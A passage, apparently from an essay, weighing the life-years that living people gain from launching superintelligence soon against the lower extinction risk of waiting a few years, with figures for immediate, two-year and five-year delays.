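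Counting only the years that living people can gain for themselves has a larger effect. Each year of waiting then brings a large loss, because 2.5 per cent of the people who count die in that year, and the model assumes that only superintelligence could have saved them. If only humanity's survival matters, the loss from a year of waiting is just the 0.1 per cent chance that something else destroys humanity first.

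But even a little concern for the future can change the advice, because life expectancy varies very little around the best launch date. Launching today gives an average of 1,120 more years of life. Waiting five years gives 1,094 and lowers the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 12. Someone who would give up 26 years to make humanity that much safer should therefore prefer to wait, even if they are far from being a strong longtermist. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would shorten life expectancy even less, since a two-year delay takes about two years off the average and lowers the risk to 16 per cent.
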